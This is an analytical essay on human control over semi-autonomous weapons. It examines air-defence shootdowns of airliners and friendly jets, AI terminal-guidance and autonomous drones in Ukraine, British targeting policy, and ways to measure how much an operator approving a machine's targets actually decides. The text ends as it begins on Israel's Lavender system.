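For decades, armed forces have used weapons that divide the work of an attack between machines and people. In an air-defence system, radar and software detect, track and classify objects in the air, and a crew either authorises the shot or can stop it. Government investigations of some of the worst mistakes show what the crews knew when they fired.

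### A catalogue of 28 systems

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons that protect a ship or base, such as the Phalanx. Another eleven defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. They include systems that campaigners consider unproblematic and others that have shot down airliners. Each entry covers what the machine does, how upgrades have changed this and, where figures exist, its response time and how many targets it can handle at once.

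In a typical air-defence system, radar finds an object and measures its path. Software then checks the path against zones that the military has approved for engagement, and ranks the threats. In manual mode, a person authorises the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its preset criteria unless the operator intervenes. People usually drive the vehicles, so nearly all the automation is for targeting, a task divided between people and machines.

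In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems fire about six seconds after detecting a target. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in that time. But they relied on public sources such as manufacturers' marketing, government factsheets and news reports, and they call their entries indicative rather than definite. Armed forces rarely publish their rules of engagement, and crews may seldom use a system's automatic mode. The response times show how fast the systems can act, not how long crews usually have. In the three cases below, the time from detection or warning to firing ranged from 45 seconds to about seven minutes.

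### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically and shared the tracks with other ships, but it could not identify the type of aircraft. The crew had to do that, and the captain decided whether to fire.

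The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes two errors by the ship's crew. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator checked its identification signal and received a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had set the equipment to listen to the area around the airport, and it did not follow the aircraft unless someone adjusted it by hand, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew never received the code again but kept the label "F-14". Only one officer in the command centre questioned the label, suggesting that the aircraft might be commercial.

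In roughly the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, a sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings show that the aircraft was climbing steadily, and the sailor's own console would also have shown this. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same information in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. The captain was following the gunboats on large screens that could not show live altitude.

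The machine's data were right but the crew believed something else, which makes this case a strong counterexample to the claim that the machine does the judging and the person merely approves. If the officers had relied more on their displays, they would have known that the aircraft was climbing. Medical officers who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. Automation bias is the opposite error, and warning this crew not to trust its computers would not have helped.

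Bode and Watts put some of the blame on the system. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 then went to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft that really was descending. This may explain the false reports, which the official investigators could not satisfactorily explain. If so, the design of the display helped cause the mistake, but the correct altitude was still available under the airliner's new number.

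The captain of the Vincennes could have refused to fire, and had already held fire once. He had permission to engage the aircraft at 20 miles if it ignored warnings, and an officer urged him to, but he waited because his ship had detected no radar emissions from it. The captain of the frigate Sides, which received the same tracking data, decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. But on the Vincennes, an officer the captain trusted was telling him that an F-14 was diving at the ship. He decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after his crew detected the aircraft. He had known of a possible threat for about four minutes, and had less than a minute for the final decision.

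Holding fire was also risky. A year earlier, the captain of the frigate Stark had chosen not to engage an Iraqi jet, which then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. American commanders in the Gulf afterwards received more freedom to fire first. Under their standing orders, crews also had to presume that any aircraft coming from Iran was hostile until they had identified it. People had therefore made part of the judgment about Flight 655 before it took off, without help from automation.

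Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of the US command for the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, given everything else the captain had heard. Crowe had initially told the public that the airliner was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

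### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot, an air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Bode and Watts draw on reviews by Britain's Ministry of Defence and the US Defense Science Board, which found that many of the problems began in the automated part of the work.

The Patriot's software, which classifies objects by features such as their flight path, classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that its criteria were based on the many such missiles in the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria catch more real missiles but also misclassify more friendly aircraft. The Patriot also sent a signal to check whether the Tornado was friendly and got no reply. The inquiry listed the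 condition of the Tornado's identification equipment among the contributing factors. If that equipment was faulty, the missing reply was weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

The crew therefore saw what looked like an incoming missile that had not identified itself, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The officer who decided was 22 and had just finished training. Bode and Watts state that American forces used the Patriot in automatic mode in that war, but the British inquiry found that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado. The crew had the authority to refuse to fire, but little on their screens would have given them a reason to.

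The crew also lacked information that the Army had. Earlier exercises had shown the identification equipment performed badly, and the Army knew the classification was not fully reliable, but it treated this as a software problem that engineers would soon fix. P3 fails here because the crew could not have known how much to doubt the label.

Patriots fired in 11 engagements during the invasion and destroyed friendly aircraft in two of them, or 18 per cent. That rate does not measure how well the crews judged, because it leaves out any friendly aircraft that the software misclassified and the crew did not fire on. It also leaves out a near miss in which a Patriot battery locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot attacked and destroyed the battery.

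### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq and put its air defences on their highest alert. Later that morning, the operator of a Tor-M1, a mobile launcher with its own radar, fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran's main airport, killing all 176 people aboard.

The launcher's radar detected and tracked the aircraft. The crew had to set the launcher's north reference, and the operator had to identify the target. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020), the crew moved the launcher and then failed to reset the reference. This rotated every direction on the operator's display by 107 degrees (105 in Iran's final report).

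| | True value | On the operator's display |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the airliner from the launcher | 143° (southeast) | 250° (roughly southwest) |
| Direction in which it was flying | 309° (northwest) | 52° (northeast) |
| Height and speed | Those of an airliner climbing after take-off | Probably unaffected |

Adding 107 to 143 gives the false direction of 250 degrees. Adding 107 to the true course gives 416, or 56 degrees after subtracting 360, which is close to the 52 the operator saw. The airport lay to the southeast, so an aircraft taking off from it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the side facing Iraq. Commanders had repeatedly warned the air-defence units that cruise missiles were coming. The false direction made the airliner look like the attack the operator was expecting, and he classified it as a threat.

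The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not get through. He fired the first missile 20 seconds later and the second half a minute after that. The coordination centre had cleared the flight to depart about 20 minutes earlier, so it might have noticed the alignment error if it had received the report, as Janes (2020) pointed out. An Iranian general claimed that the operator had only ten seconds to decide, but according to the recorded times, 45 seconds passed between detection and the first launch.

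P2 fails in this case. Finding north is a technical task that involves no judgment about whom to attack, yet a mistake in it changed what the operator believed about the target. P4 also fails, because the operator understood the launcher's mode but was wrong about where it was facing. The accident shows that the functions were not separable, but it is not evidence against automating the alignment, because a person made the alignment error. The airliner was broadcasting its true position, and software that compared such broadcasts with the radar picture might have exposed the error.

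The operator still had ways to recognise the airliner. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) concluded that the misalignment alone should not have led to a launch. The misalignment would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or made a climb look like a descent. If the launcher had a working camera, the operator might have seen the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. However, the Canadian investigators did not know how precisely this launcher displayed altitude, and they thought its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be incompatible with civilian transponders. Experts they consulted suggested that the operator may have focused on his assigned sector, which the misalignment would have made appear to face Iraq.

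Others also had a chance to find the error. Nine flights had left the airport before Flight 752, and *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, an excerpt from the Canadian report, argues that they too would probably have appeared to come from the southwest. Iran says the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, in which case its radar may not have shown the earlier flights. The Canadian investigators found this hard to believe of a unit on high alert.

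The operator could realistically have refused to fire, and Iran's procedures required him to if he could not reach the coordination centre. The loitering munition can follow a similar rule by flying home when it loses its link, but on the Tor-M1 the rule depended on a person obeying it. A launcher that could not fire without a code from the centre would have given the operator less freedom and his commanders more control.

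Most of what is known about the misalignment comes from Iran, which denied for three days that it had shot the aircraft down and later left the military's wider role out of its accident investigation. The Canadian investigators considered such a misalignment possible and found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a threat. They could not establish how the misalignment happened or exactly what the operator saw.

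### Whether the human role had become meaningless

Bode and Watts conclude that human control over specific targeting decisions in air defence has, in some situations, become "meaningless". They argue that the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and that years of upgrades have left people with less to decide. They think armed forces have come to accept this reduced role as normal. In their view, blaming an accident on human error hides how the system's design made the operator likely to fail.

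Officials have mostly explained the accidents in other ways. Crowe emphasised the pressure of combat and thought the captain of the Vincennes had acted reasonably, while Crist recommended research into how stress affects crews. Iran blamed its operator. The Canadian government also blamed the operator's commanders and Iran's decision to keep the airspace open. If these explanations are right, people have a real role in the firing decision, and armed forces can help them perform it better by improving training, procedures and displays.

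The Patriot case supports Bode and Watts best, because the crew had almost no independent evidence with which to question the software. Their conclusion fits Flight 655 less well. Two captains had access to the same tracking data and made different decisions, which would be surprising if the human role were meaningless. Bode and Watts reply that the ship was the first Aegis cruiser in combat and that its crew faced more information than they could handle. Those conditions explain why the task was hard, but they don't make it meaningless. The operator who shot down Flight 752 could have prevented the disaster by following the rules, so his decision mattered a great deal.

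Automation can contribute to the lack of skill that officials later blame for an accident. Bode and Watts report that the US Army became so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War that it reduced its crews' training and experience. But training may not have been the problem in Iran, where the Canadian investigators had unconfirmed information that the operator was himself an instructor on the system.

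Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives a different reason for keeping a person in the loop. If a weapon needs approval for every attack, a person can stop it after the first mistake, whereas an autonomous weapon might repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition. All three accidents are compatible with this argument, because it claims that a person can limit the damage, not prevent every wrong shot. But requiring approval offers little protection if the person does not recognise the mistake. The Iranian operator fired again at the same airliner, and Patriot crews shot down the F-18 about a week after the Tornado.

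Like the transport accidents, these cases leave out the times when nothing went wrong, so they cannot show how often crews catch a machine's errors or whether fully automatic systems would do better. They do show that a person can have the authority to refuse without knowing enough to use that authority well.

After 2003, American commanders required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the air force's controlling authority before firing. This gave the decision to people who would probably know more about where friendly aircraft were. According to John Hawley, an Army psychologist whom Bode and Watts cite, the requirement also "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to wait for permission.

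## Drones that steer and track while a person picks the target

With most AI-assisted attack drones in Ukraine, a pilot finds the target on live video and software completes the approach, whereas in an air-defence system the machine finds an object and the crew decides whether to fire at it. Up to August 2026, Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision at scale only for the final approach, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Both were also testing drones that choose their own targets. Such drones had reportedly killed soldiers in one attack and civilians in another.

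### What the pilot has decided when the link fails

A pilot flying a drone by hand towards the truck in the field can see the road, the truck and anyone standing near it. Once the pilot marks the truck on the screen, software tracks it and steers the drone towards it. Engineers call this terminal guidance, or a terminal lock. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone keeps flying towards the truck, but the pilot can no longer see its video or send it commands.

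By that point the pilot has decided which object to attack, judged it a proper target and committed to the strike. The pilot can no longer switch to another vehicle, or break off if an ambulance pulls up alongside. Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot is in much the same position after firing a missile, and often knows less about the target than the drone pilot, who has seen it.

The terminal lock is the most favourable case for divided autonomy. Automation begins after the pilot picks the target, so it can't shape what the pilot sees beforehand, which is close to what P2 requires. The pilot has personally searched the ground and can refuse by not marking anything, which helps with P3. For P4, the pilot has to remember only one rule about what the drone will do once the link fails.

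How much control the person keeps depends on how long the drone flies alone. If the link fails three seconds before impact, little is likely to change around the targeted truck, but in two minutes the truck may reach a market. The software also has to keep tracking the right object. If the truck passes behind some trees and a similar one comes out first, the drone may attack a vehicle that nobody chose, and with the link down nobody will know until later, if at all.

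### Approving a candidate and searching for a category

The example munition works differently, because its software finds the truck and its operator only approves or refuses the attack. Other drones have no operator when they attack. People send them to an area, where they attack whatever matches a category, such as military vehicles.

| | Terminal lock | Approval of candidates | Search for a category |
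|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the object | Pilot, on live video | Software | Software |
| Who picks it | Pilot | Software proposes, operator approves or refuses | Software |
| Link fails before a person has picked or approved an object | No attack on any chosen object | No attack | Attack goes ahead |
| Link fails afterwards | Attack goes ahead | Attack goes ahead | Nobody picks an object |

All three can complete an attack without a working link, so claims about the spread of autonomy are hard to interpret. 24 Канал's report that Ukraine was using more drones with this ability could be true even if all of them had only a lock. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jammed. Meduza later stated, more specifically, that only the lock was in use at scale. Both reports could be true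 if few drones can choose their own targets, or if units seldom use that ability. Meduza gives no counts for any type.

Software that proposes targets is often part of a network that serves many weapons, so a count of drones would miss it. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the policy institute cep, reports that Ukraine trains targeting models on battlefield data within Delta, its command system for finding and attacking targets. Autonomous targeting has so far mostly been used against targets like missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects it to spread to more kinds of target and more settings as sensors and AI improve.

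### How a lock can become a search

No single upgrade turns a drone with a lock into one that hunts for a category. Designers could start with the hand-flown drone and add functions one at a time:

1. The software finds the truck again after losing sight of it.
2. The software outlines every vehicle in the video, and the pilot picks one.
3. The software proposes one vehicle, and the pilot approves or refuses.
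4. If the link fails before the pilot answers, the drone attacks the proposed vehicle.
5. The drone flies without a link from the start.

The pilot clearly stops choosing the target once the drone may attack a target it has proposed without receiving a reply. Before that, the drone attacks only what a pilot has picked or approved, unless the software confuses two vehicles. Afterwards, whether a person makes the choice depends on jamming, so the same drone could make one attack with a human decision and the next without one. Removing the link altogether only makes the loss of choice permanent.

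The pilot's choice shrinks earlier, though, when the software proposes a single target instead of outlining vehicles on the video, because the pilot can no longer pick a vehicle the software has missed. Whether approving a proposal still counts as choosing depends on how people approve in practice. Even the addition that seems most harmless, finding the truck again after losing sight of it, requires software to judge whether two sightings show the same truck. The looser the match it accepts, the closer the drone comes to attacking any truck of that type.

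Some of these changes may need only new software. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that armed forces write rules for a weapon, buy it and then maintain it, but an update a week later could greatly expand what it does. It also warns that commanders may come to see removing the person as a practical necessity, without waiting for formal approval. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) separates what an AI system can do from the rules on how people use it. If a drone can attack a target it has proposed when the pilot hasn't answered, but its unit has orders to keep that function off, the pilot's choice depends on the order.

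Ukraine has such a rule, but accounts of it differ. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI during the final stage of interception, which, taken literally, would outlaw the ordinary terminal lock. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which would permit the lock. The second description is probably more accurate, since Ukrainian pilots use locks widely.

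### The test near Bakhmut

Around the middle of 2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, to attack whatever they found. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the magazine published his account on 10 June 2026. He said that nobody had a connection to the drones or could see their video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Pilots later flew other drones over the area, and the reported toll was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

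Later articles turned this into firmer numbers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two deaths, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) reports at least two. Both figures trace back to one man, Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rule, so the story also advertises his product. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Nobody watched the attack as it happened. The deaths were inferred from what pilots saw afterwards, on a front line where soldiers were also dying in other ways.

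If the account is right, software chose whom to kill within an area and time that people had set. A defender of the weapon could answer that a front line without civilians is about the best place to use it, and that Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for strict limits on space and time might cover this use. But the law of war also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and no one was in a position to notice them and spare them.

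Ukraine seems to have run the test only once. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown keeping people in the loop to be militarily better. That is possible, but the rule against such attacks would also explain why there was no second test. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at the press event indicated that the government was talking to defence companies about whether to loosen the rule. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step.

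### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing three civilians. According to Ukrainian officials and experts, people had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where its software would choose what to hit. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a nearby building. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

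Investigators found that the drones in this series of attacks had cameras and small computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drones by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need one either. The code on the drone's computer is better evidence of autonomous targeting, because Ukrainian experts say it showed what kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

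Nearly all of this information comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers inside two of the other drones, and the American chipmaker Nvidia confirmed the hardware was its own. That verifies the parts, but not what the software did on 6 July.

Who chose the target is also debatable. Meduza calls the drone fully autonomous, as does the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which omits that they also picked one particular gas station. Jean-Marc Rickli, a security researcher quoted in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), describes AI-enhanced drones as able to engage a target "that was not predetermined". In Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose the place beforehand but left the software to choose what to hit there.

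The software's choice of object may have made little difference to the three people who died. They died because Russian forces sent an explosive drone to a gas station in a city and it failed to clear a building. A missile aimed at the same coordinates could also have killed them, as could a drone with a terminal lock whose link had just failed. The attack is therefore weak evidence that software picks worse targets than people do. It is better evidence that losing the link removes a pilot's chance to call off an attack. A pilot watching the video might have seen the people and turned away, although one with orders to hit a gas station might not have.

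Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Ukraine. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were running their own tests in Crimea, using systems that select targets independently. By late August, no deaths had been reported from the Crimean tests.

### British plans

British policy from 2022 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and engaging targets. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that some officials want that involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but also that Britain needs "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". Both statements can be true only of a weapon with two modes, one that requires human approval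 to strike and one that doesn't. Such a weapon would meet the United Nations expert group's capability test in either mode, and its operators would have to know which mode it was in.

Carns, who has since left office, warns in PoliticsHome's *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns* (2026) that Britain is falling behind in making drones. Cole and Wilkinson write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that the new government has "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. When an MP asked in October how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office listed its work at the United Nations and in NATO. It promised "safe, legal and ethical" use but gave no rule on who selects targets (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

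Britain's largest project in this area, the Digital Targeting Web, concerns recommendations to people. It is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces, at a cost of more than £1 billion. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the government has committed to a basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. One part is the army's Asgard network. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* quotes a reporter at a briefing who said the prototype included "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools". These tools resemble the example munition's request for approval, but they serve a whole force.

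*Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the policy's wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That wording could cover a pilot who marks a truck, an officer who approves a recommendation, or a planner who names an area and a category of target. The ministry could be more precise, since it has its own five-level scale, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous", according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

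### Whether a lock is better than a failing link

A drone without a target lock is still dangerous when its link fails, because it comes down somewhere and its pilot can't call it off. Jamming removes the pilot's power to abort with or without a lock, so defenders of the lock can argue that it takes away no further control and makes the drone more likely to hit the target the pilot chose.

Suppose the link fails near the end of 100 attacks. Without a lock, 30 drones hit the chosen vehicle; with one, 80 do. The rest come down elsewhere. Suppose also that in 5 of the 100 attacks, somebody walks up to the vehicle after the link has failed, and a pilot who could still see would have called off the strike. On average, 1.5 of those 5 drones hit the vehicle without a lock, and 4 do with one. The lock therefore prevents 50 stray explosions but adds 2.5 strikes that the pilot would have stopped. On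 balance, this is probably better for civilians in a town, but it may not be in open country, where most strays hit soil.

The comparison also assumes the lock doesn't change the number of attacks. Commanders who trust it may attack in places where jamming used to deter them. With three times as many attacks, the totals would be 60 strays and 12 strikes the pilot would have stopped. To find the real figures, armed forces would have to record where their drones came down and whom they hit. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

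Other defences of autonomy extend well beyond drones that track a target a person has picked. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion article, expects responsible governments to use autonomous weapons for greater precision and less risk to soldiers, provided they attack only military objectives. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* argues that people should set the rules and supervise when threats arrive too fast for anyone to decide on each shot. This approach suits missile defence but works badly for a jammed attack drone, because nobody can supervise a drone they have lost contact with.

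Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that once jamming begins, the only human input to a drone that chooses its own targets is what people entered before launch, and nobody can verify what the drone saw or aimed at. A commander whose drone kills unforeseeably would then be unlikely to face prosecution, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. The objection is weaker for a terminal lock, because the pilot has seen the target on video and picked it. Investigators can ask what the pilot saw and why it seemed a proper target, even if the record of the last seconds is missing.

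Another worry is that the lock is one step in a longer process. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story based on technology that armed forces already use, follows an attack through six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage. It warns that human oversight is "steadily disappearing" as algorithms take over more of the work. The lock does not make this inevitable. An army could allow its drones to attack only objects that a pilot has marked on live video, and add no further functions. But it would have to give up every attack in which jamming started before the pilot had found a target, which is presumably one reason Russia and Ukraine are testing drones that can find their own targets.

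## When approving a target amounts to handing over the judgment

A pilot who marks a truck on live video has plainly chosen it. When software proposes the truck, an operator who approves it may also have chosen it or may only have pressed a button, and the weapon's log would show the same approval in either case.

A de facto transfer of judgment occurs when a person has formal authority over a decision but a machine determines it in practice. Critics of divided autonomy think this often happens when an operator approves a target. In open delegation, by contrast, people knowingly leave the choice to the machine. The crew that launches a Harpy knows that the weapon will select which radar to attack, and nobody claims afterwards that a crew member selected it. Open delegation may still be wrong, but people can see it and argue about it. After a de facto transfer, an army can sincerely report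 that its operator chose the target, even though the machine made the choice in practice.

Handing over the judgment also differs from ordinary reliance on instruments. A pilot who trusts an altimeter learns the altitude and still has to decide what to do. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to the course the archer set. Nobody controls the arrow in flight, but it does what the archer intended. The label "military truck" is harder to classify because it is a reading, like an altitude, but also answers most of the question the operator is supposed to decide.

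### Four people and the same truck

Suppose the munition's area contains 20 vehicles, including the truck, and there will be at most one attack. Four people could be responsible for the attack, each with a different amount left to decide.

| Person | What the machine settles | What the person settles | Results open to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer who picks by eye | Nothing | Which of the 20 vehicles to attack, if any | 21 |
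| Operator with a shortlist of five | That 15 vehicles are not candidates | Which of the five to attack, if any | 6 |
| Operator with one recommendation | That 19 vehicles are not candidates | Whether to attack this one | 2 |
| Commander who sets a category | Which vehicle to attack | The category, area and time, before launch | None after launch |

The numbers in the last column measure how much room for judgment each person has, not how well they use it. An observer who fires at the first vehicle in sight exercises less judgment than an operator who studies one truck for three minutes and then refuses. For an operator who always takes the top entry, a shortlist is no different in practice from a single recommendation.

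The commander has openly delegated the choice of target, so the dispute in that case is whether the limits were good enough. The risk of handing over the judgment in practice, without saying so, applies mainly to the two operators, because everyone describes them as choosing the target.

### Tests for a transfer of judgment

Four questions help to tell whether an operator still decides:

1. If the person had judged differently, would the outcome have been different?
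2. Did the person have information about the target besides the machine's own conclusion?
3. Did the person have time to use it?
4. Could the person refuse without penalty?

Formally, the munition's operator always passes the first test, because a refusal stops the attack. A better way to apply the test is to compare the decisions different people make in the same role. The captains of the Vincennes and the Sides had the same tracking data and reached different decisions, so it mattered who was deciding. If 50 operators all approved the same 100 pictures, including pictures of ambulances, it would not matter which of them was on duty.

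Devitt's account of knowledge explains why independent information matters. A soldier in a tank is about to fire at a building when a data feed warns that civilians are walking past it. An enemy has replaced the feed with a false one, but by coincidence there are civilians outside. The soldier's belief is true, and reasonable given how reliable the feed has been, but the soldier would have believed it even if the street had been empty. Similarly, an operator who approves a strike on a real military truck because of its label alone is right but has not confirmed what the truck is. Devitt suggests that a drone that normally relies on its own software, a human operator and outside intelligence may have to withdraw if it loses contact with the operator and the intelligence source.

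The operator can get independent information without a second sensor. Live video from the same camera can show a stretcher that the label leaves out, although it can't show anything the camera fails to capture.

The penalty in the last test is personal. An operator who must explain every refusal to a superior, but never an approval, has a reason to approve that has nothing to do with the truck. Losing a genuine target is not a penalty in this sense, and the operator ought to weigh that possibility.

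An operator who lacks information, time or the freedom to refuse has only formal power to change the outcome. The experiments on automation bias suggest that even an operator who has all three may still approve everything out of habit. Somebody has to review many decisions together to detect this.

### A measure of influence

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an older measure that scores a person's responsibility for one known outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made the person's action decisive. The munition's operator was already decisive, because a refusal would have prevented the strike. N is therefore 0 and the score is 1, and an operator who approves every target gets the same score for each strike.

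Their own measure averages over many decisions. Roughly, it is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once somebody knows the machine's output:

Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is the machine's recommendation, and Z is whether an attack follows. H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which measures how uncertain Z is, in bits. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. The person scores 0 if the recommendation always predicts the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and 1, or 100 per cent, if it does not help predict the outcome at all.

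Suppose the software recommends an attack half the time and holding fire the other half, and the operator follows both kinds of advice equally often. Attacks then also happen half the time, so H(Z) is exactly 1 bit. For an operator who follows 99 per cent of recommendations, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits

and the score is about 8 per cent.

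| Share of recommendations followed | Uncertainty left, in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 72% |
| 50%, by tossing a coin | 1 | 100% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

The measure detects human influence that is independent of the machine, but it does not assess whether the operator's judgment is good. An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest score without looking at the truck. One who follows 99 per cent of the machine's recommendations scores low, but may have caught every mistake if the machine makes one in a hundred. One who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores zero, because the machine's output still predicts the result perfectly.

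Testers also have to count the vehicles that the software rejected, since the software decided those too. If they count only requests for approval, the recommendation is always "attack", so knowing it removes no uncertainty about the decision. An operator who approved 99 per cent of the requests would then score 100 per cent.

An invented example compares two search areas. In the first, the software flagged 27 of 200 vehicles and the operator approved about 20 strikes, which gives a score of 24 per cent for the operator's influence. In the second, the software flagged about 14 vehicles and the operator approved about 7 strikes, for a score of 32 per cent. The operator therefore scored higher for influence in the second area, where 41 per cent of the approvals were wrong, than in the first, where 14 per cent were.

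Douer and Meyer also calculated how much influence a perfectly rational operator would have over a weapon that classifies targets. The operator's share depends largely on sensitivity, meaning how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's, the person's share falls below 20 per cent. When the two are equally sensitive, it is between 40 and 60 per cent if both are accurate and between 60 and 80 per cent if both are poor. A low share can therefore result from sensibly relying on a very good machine.

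The person's share also depends on values. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, the person's share is under 10 per cent if their thresholds for attacking are similar, but between 40 and 50 per cent if the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. An operator who cares much more about civilians than the software's designers did has a reason to overrule the machine even when it is more sensitive.

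These results assume that the operator knows the machine's abilities and observes something the machine doesn't, such as what an object looks like when the machine has analysed its radio signals. The munition's operator sees only what its camera captures, so a rational operator would probably contribute less. The model also leaves out time, so a weapon that waits for approval and one that attacks unless somebody vetoes it can get the same score. Even so, the model supports the conclusion that a person can hold an important function and contribute very little to the result, which counts against P3 as designers often use it. Douer and Meyer call simple demands for a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile".

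People seem to notice when they have little influence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what participants did in experiments and how responsible they felt. When the model predicted a larger share of responsibility for participants, they had more influence on the decisions and felt more responsible. About half of the effect on how responsible they felt came through their own behaviour.

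### Approval times in Gaza

The most detailed public claims about approval in AI-assisted targeting date from April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In Fortune's (2024) summary of those accounts, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list at one point held as many as 37,000 people. Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that Lavender was right only 90 per cent of the time. If that figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

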